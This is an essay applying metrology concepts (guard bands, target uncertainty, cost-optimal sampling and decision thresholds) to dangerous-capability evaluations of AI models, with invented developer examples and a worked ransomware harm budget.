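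A guard band reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. In one of JCGM's examples, 90 of every 100 resistors a factory makes meet the specification. Inspectors using a narrow guard band accept 84 of the 100, of which 83 are good, so the share of bad resistors falls from 10% to about 1%. But they also reject 16, of which 7 are good.

A guard band can also be placed above the limit, for when one wants clear proof before acting. If police measure speed with a relative uncertainty of 2% and want to be 99.9% sure that a driver has broken a limit of 100 km/h, they should only issue tickets from 107 km/h. A developer that added safeguards only after proving that a model was dangerous would be applying the same rule. With the invented numbers and a 5% risk, it would wait for an estimate of 5.67, whereas the cautious rule would already require safeguards from 1.59. OpenAI was cautious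 with GPT-5. Anterola and colleagues report that the company treated the model as High in biology although it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model met the threshold.

I think the best argument for a guard band below the threshold is about incentives.

If the acceptable risk of false acceptance stays at 5%, an imprecise test lowers the highest passing estimate, and the developer has to add unnecessary safeguards. Reducing the uncertainty from 0.387 to 0.25 would raise that limit from 1.59 to 1.99. With no guard band, the public would bear much of the risk from an imprecise test, and the developer would have less reason to improve it.

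A developer that uses a guard band should publish it. Greenwood, Bosnjakovic and colleagues (2021), in *GUM-LPU uncertainty evaluation*, show that a bare "pass" can't be used in a later calculation because it gives no uncertainty. If the statement also includes the limit, the guard band and the maximum risk, a reader can recover the uncertainty by dividing the guard band by the multiple for the stated risk, which is 1.645 for a 5% risk. For a threshold of 3 and a highest passing estimate of 1.99, this gives ln(3/1.99)/1.645, or 0.25. Publishing these three numbers would improve on current practice. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers lack specific guidance on presenting risk estimates so that they are useful for decisions and still show the uncertainty.

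### The target uncertainty

*Setting and Using Target Uncertainty in Chemical Measurement* (Bettencourt da Silva and Williams, 2015) explains how to choose a target uncertainty, the largest uncertainty acceptable for a result's intended use, when no regulation sets one. For a single limit, the target is the difference the measurement must resolve, divided by the multiple of the standard uncertainty that corresponds to the acceptable risk.

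On a log scale, with an estimate $\hat y$ below the threshold $T$ and a 5% risk of false acceptance, the target is

$$u_{\text{target}} = \frac{\ln(T/\hat y)}{1.645}.$$

For the invented developer, this is ln(3/1.99)/1.645 = 0.412/1.645, or 0.25. The current uncertainty of 0.387 is about one and a half times as large.

When no regulation sets the target, Bettencourt da Silva and Williams allow the estimated uncertainty to exceed it by 20% to 30%, because uncertainty estimates are imprecise. That may be reasonable in a chemistry laboratory, but it would be generous here. Exceeding the invented target by 20% raises the risk of false acceptance from 5% to 8.5%, and exceeding it by 30% raises the risk to 10%.

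The formula requires an estimate, which an evaluator planning a first test doesn't have. The chemists solve this by choosing in advance a true value that should pass the test. Their example is an alloy that must contain at least 800 parts per thousand of gold. Good manufacturers stay within 5 parts of their intended composition, so the laboratory wants an alloy with 805 parts to pass at least 99% of the time. The multiple for 99% is 2.33, so the target uncertainty is 5/2.33, or 2.1 parts per thousand.

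In that example the laboratory compares its result directly with the limit. An evaluator who also uses a guard band has to allow for two things: the guard band itself, and the chance that the estimate comes out higher than the true value. If $z$ is the multiple for the desired chance of passing, the target becomes

$$u_{\text{target}} = \frac{\ln(T/Y_{\text{true}})}{1.645 + z}.$$

With a threshold of 3 and a 5% risk of false acceptance, the targets are:

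| True uplift ratio the test should clear | Even chance of passing | 80% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no uplift) | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| 1.5 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| 2.5 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

A developer that expects a ratio of about 1.5 and wants an 80% chance of showing that the model is below the threshold should therefore plan for an uncertainty of 0.28. If it expects a ratio of 2.5, it would need far more precision than any published uplift trial has achieved, and might do better to apply the safeguards and skip the test.

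The table also shows a weakness in the invented developer's target of 0.25. New data will move the estimate as well as narrow its uncertainty, and the estimate is about as likely to rise as to fall, so meeting the target gives the developer only about an even chance of clearing the model.

### Dividing the allowance among the stages

The developer's uncertainties are 20% for the trial result $U$, 14% for the benchmark ratio $S$ and 30% for the real-conditions factor $t$. The uncertainty in $t$ alone exceeds the 25% target, so more precise values of $U$ and $S$ can't be enough at the current estimate. Even if the developer knew both exactly, the risk of false acceptance would be 8.5%. Better data on $U$ and $S$ could still clear the model, but only by lowering the estimate below 1.83.

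Suppose the developer halves the uncertainty of $t$ to 15%. The target allows a total variance of 0.0627, and $t$ now contributes 0.0225, which leaves 0.040 for $U$ and $S$ together, less than the 0.0596 they currently contribute.

The cheapest way to divide the 0.040 depends on what each stage costs. Let stage $i$ have $n_i$ observations at a cost of $c_i$ each, and let its variance be $a_i/n_i$. The developer wants to minimise the total cost $\sum c_i n_i$ while keeping the total variance $\sum a_i/n_i$ equal to the allowance $V$. The standard method is to add the constraint to the cost, weighted by an unknown number $\lambda$ called a Lagrange multiplier:

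$$L = \sum_i c_i n_i + \lambda\left(\sum_i \frac{a_i}{n_i} - V\right).$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to each $n_i$ is zero, so $c_i = \lambda a_i/n_i^2$, and $n_i$ is proportional to $\sqrt{a_i/c_i}$. Putting this back into the constraint gives

$$n_i = \sqrt{\frac{a_i}{c_i}}\;\frac{\sum_j\sqrt{a_jc_j}}{V}, \qquad \text{total cost} = \frac{\left(\sum_j\sqrt{a_jc_j}\right)^2}{V}.$$

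Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the 14% for $S$ came from 200 tasks at USD 20 each and the 20% for $U$ from 50 participants at USD 2,000 each. Then $a_S = 0.14^2 \times 200 = 3.92$ and $a_U = 0.20^2 \times 50 = 2.0$. The cheapest plan has 794 tasks and 57 participants and costs about USD 130,000. Giving $U$ and $S$ equal shares of the variance would take 195 tasks and 100 participants and cost about USD 204,000.

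In the cheapest plan, each stage's share of the spending equals its share of the variance, and the trial accounts for 88% of both. Participants cost a hundred times as much as tasks, so it is cheaper to make the benchmark very precise and leave most of the uncertainty in the trial.

If the developer has already paid for the first 200 tasks and 50 participants, the plan costs another USD 26,000, compared with USD 100,000 for equal shares. This assumes the developer can still run the earlier model's trial under the same conditions, which may not be possible a year later.

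### Why more tasks are not enough

The plan assumes that all of the uncertainty in $S$ shrinks as tasks are added, but the parts from the judge's 200 expert labels and the earlier model's score do not. The plan requires an uncertainty of 7.0% in $S$. With 794 tasks and the same labels, the uncertainty would be 10.3%, and even with unlimited tasks it would be 8.6%. The developer would have paid for 594 extra tasks and still missed its target slightly, with a false-acceptance risk of 5.7% instead of 5%.

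Treating labels as a third item with its own price fixes this. If each label costs USD 50, the same method gives the third plan below.

| Plan (all invented, with $t$ at 15%) | Tasks | Expert labels | Participants | Cost in USD | Meets the target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares for $U$ and $S$ | 195 | 200 (already paid for) | 100 | 204,000 | Almost |
| Cheapest, ignoring labels | 794 | 200 (already paid for) | 57 | 130,000 | No |
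| Cheapest, including labels | 721 | 315 | 64 | 158,000 | Yes |
| Experts grade every answer | 267 | 267 | 60 | 139,000 | Yes |

The last plan drops the judge and costs USD 19,000 less than the plan that uses it. A method that combines the two kinds of grade, such as PPI++, might do better than either plan.

The number of labels matters more than the mix of correct and wrong answers among them. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a pilot sample of about ten correct and ten wrong answers, estimating the judge's error rates from it, and then choosing the mix that gives the narrowest interval. For the invented judge, the best mix is 37% correct answers and 63% wrong ones, which reduces the variance from the labels by only 6% compared with equal numbers. A random sample of the new model's answers, 41% of which are correct, would do almost as well as the best mix.

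The quality of the judge matters more. Fiedler points out that the variance of a corrected score grows as $1/D^2$, where $D$ is the denominator in the correction for the judge's mistakes. So halving $D$ multiplies the number of tasks and labels needed by about four. Reusing another model's labels saves less than it seems to, because the evaluator still needs some new ones to check that the judge treats both models alike.

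### Replacing stages with a direct measurement

The plans above assume that the developer can halve the uncertainty of $t$, but leave out the cost of doing so. One way would be to run a written trial and a realistic trial of the same model and divide one uplift ratio by the other. If participants in both trials varied as much as those in the invented trial, reducing the uncertainty to 15% would take 178 people in each trial, or about USD 710,000 in total at USD 2,000 a person.

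But $U \times t$ is the earlier model's uplift ratio under real conditions, so a developer that could run a realistic trial would do better to use its result directly. Running the trial with the new model would be better still, because it would make $S$ unnecessary too. On the same assumptions, a single trial of the new model would reach the target of 0.25 with 32 people.

A realistic trial would cost more per person, and its results might vary more. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, with 153 people, had a relative uncertainty of 65% for the core sequence of tasks, where few succeeded, but only 13% for an easier task. Reaching 25% would have taken about 1,000 people for the core sequence and about 40 for the easier task. The choice of task could therefore affect the budget far more than how the money is divided between stages.

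The developer also doesn't have to choose between the chain and a direct trial. JCGM gives the rule for combining independent, normally distributed information about the same quantity. The best estimate is an average weighted by $1/u^2$, and its uncertainty is

$$u = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1/u_1^2 + 1/u_2^2}}.$$

The chain has an uncertainty of 0.387. Combining it with a direct trial that has an uncertainty of 0.33, which would take 19 people in the invented example, reduces the uncertainty to 0.25. The chain's estimate therefore still has some value, despite the poor precision of $t$. If the two estimates disagreed by much more than their uncertainties, the developer would also learn that something was wrong with one of them.

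### A budget for one type of cyberattack

Anterola and colleagues publish enough figures for a partial budget of a real estimate. The calculation below is new and uses their numbers.

For ransomware attacks on large companies, they start from 50,000 attempts a year and assume that AI adds 10%. The extra attempts succeed 60% of the time, based on Mythos Preview completing 6 of 10 runs on AISI's simulated network, and each success costs USD 4 million. This gives USD 12 billion a year in extra harm. Like all their dollar figures, this one is proportional to the global baseline of USD 500 billion.

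Six successes in ten runs have a relative uncertainty of √(0.4/6), or 26%. The baseline's is about 70% on a log scale.

| Input | Uncertainty | Share of variance with 10 runs | Share with 100 runs at the same success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline harm | 70% | 88% | 99% |
| Completion rate | 26% with 10 runs, 8% with 100 | 12% | 1% |
| Result | | 75% uncertainty | 70% uncertainty |

Ten times as many runs would reduce the total uncertainty only from 75% to 70%. Halving the uncertainty of the baseline would reduce the total to 43%. An evaluator who wanted a more precise dollar figure should therefore spend money on victim surveys and insurance data before buying more computing time.

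The interval behind the 70% is lopsided, with its lower end at a fifth of the central estimate and its upper end at twice the estimate. An evaluator worried about false acceptance cares mainly about the upper side, where the uncertainty is ln(2)/1.645, or 42%. With that figure, the baseline would still cause 73% of the variance, and ten times as many runs would reduce the total uncertainty from 49% to 43%. The budget also treats the 10% increase in attempts as exact, because nobody has published an uncertainty for it. Including one would further reduce the completion rate's share of the variance. This fits SaferAI's finding that experts' estimates vary more for quantities than for probabilities.

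The completion rate, the only input that AISI measured directly, matters even less to the total across all ten types of attack. The total is USD 67.9 billion with 6 completions out of 10. It would be USD 55.9 billion with 2 and still USD 49.9 billion with none, because most of the estimated harm comes from simpler crimes that don't depend on this test.

### Far from the threshold and close to it

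How much this uncertainty matters depends on how far the estimate is from the USD 1 billion reference in California's law. For public access, the estimate is 68 times the reference. That is a distance of 4.2 on a natural-log scale, six times the baseline's uncertainty of 0.70. Better baseline data or more runs on the simulated network would be very unlikely to change the conclusion. Only a serious error in the formula, or in several assumptions at once, could change it.

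For access limited to trusted users, the estimate is USD 0.32 billion, so the distance to the threshold is ln(1/0.32), or 1.14. Dividing by 1.645 gives a target uncertainty of 0.69. The baseline's uncertainty of 0.70 already uses all of it, just as $t$ does in the invented example. The exposure factors describe how much of the risk remains when only trusted users have access. If the evaluator counts only the upper side of the baseline's interval, these factors could have an uncertainty of 0.55. The evaluator would then have to be 90% sure that they were right to within a factor of about 2.5 either way.

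Anterola and colleagues calculate that trusted access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access to keep the harm below USD 1 billion. Nobody has shown that trusted access achieves this. Checking it requires data on how often identity checks admit the wrong people, how often users get around a model's refusals, and how often attackers take over accounts. If the decision is about trusted access, an evaluator should spend money on collecting these data, because more tests of the model's hacking ability would hardly help.

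### When one error costs more than the other

A 5% risk of false acceptance is a convention, and an evaluator can derive a better figure from the costs of the two errors. Let a false acceptance cost $R$ times as much as a false rejection, and let $p$ be the probability that the model is above the threshold. Skipping the safeguards has an expected cost of $pR$, and applying them has an expected cost of $1 - p$. Safeguards are therefore worth it whenever

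$$p > \frac{1}{1+R}.$$

A limit of 5% corresponds to $R = 19$. The hypothetical developer, with a 14% chance of being above the threshold, should apply safeguards if a false acceptance would be more than about six times as bad as a false rejection.

| Cost of false acceptance relative to false rejection | Acceptable risk | Target uncertainty at an estimate of 1.99 | Cheapest plan for $U$ and $S$, with $t$ at 15% and ignoring labels |
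|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 0.49 | No new data needed |
| 9 | 10% | 0.32 | No new data needed |
| 19 | 5% | 0.25 | USD 130,000 |
| 99 | 1% | 0.18 | Almost USD 600,000 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 0.13 | Impossible, because $t$ alone exceeds the target |

For a capability that could contribute to mass deaths, a ratio of 19 looks low. A ratio of 99 or 999 seems easier to defend, but proving that a model is safe enough then becomes much more expensive or unaffordable. Low risks also depend on the far tail of the distribution, where a log-normal curve that fits well near the middle may be badly wrong. With stakes this high, a developer whose estimate is two thirds of the threshold should usually apply the safeguards rather than try to prove they are unnecessary.

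JCGM treats the choice of limits as a business or policy decision rather than part of the technical work of measurement. For AI, regulators or outside reviewers have a better claim than developers to set the acceptable risk. A developer bears most of the losses from false rejection but only part of those from false acceptance, so if it considers only its own losses, it will choose too low a value of $R$. Once the acceptable risk is set, evaluators can work out the precision it requires.

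### When to stop measuring

More precision is worth getting only if it could change the decision. For public access to a model like Mythos Preview, it almost certainly couldn't, at least against the USD 1 billion reference. The invented developer would gain little from adding participants and tasks until it has a way to improve $t$ or avoid it.

New data that could change the decision may still cost more than they are worth. Bettencourt da Silva and Williams describe an approach that minimises the combined cost of measurement and wrong decisions, but note that it is difficult when the economic impact is hard to quantify. The impact of a catastrophe is hard to quantify, but the cost of safeguards is much easier to estimate and gives an upper limit on what the developer should spend on new data. Without new data, the invented developer has to apply safeguards. The USD 130,000 plan would give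 it about an even chance of avoiding them, so the plan is worth its price only if avoiding the safeguards would save more than USD 260,000. Including the cost of improving $t$ and the risk that remains after the model passes would raise that figure.

A developer also shouldn't keep testing until it gets a result it likes. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold and has a 5% chance of passing each independent test. Its chance of passing at least one of five tests is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. For their proposed cyber threshold, Anterola and colleagues want developers to fix the number of runs and the test setup in advance. A developer could do the same for a whole chain of estimates by registering the acceptable risk, the target uncertainty and the number of observations at each stage before testing starts. If it later needs more data, it should combine the new results with the earlier ones instead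 of discarding the earlier ones, and allow for the extra look at the data when it sets the guard band.
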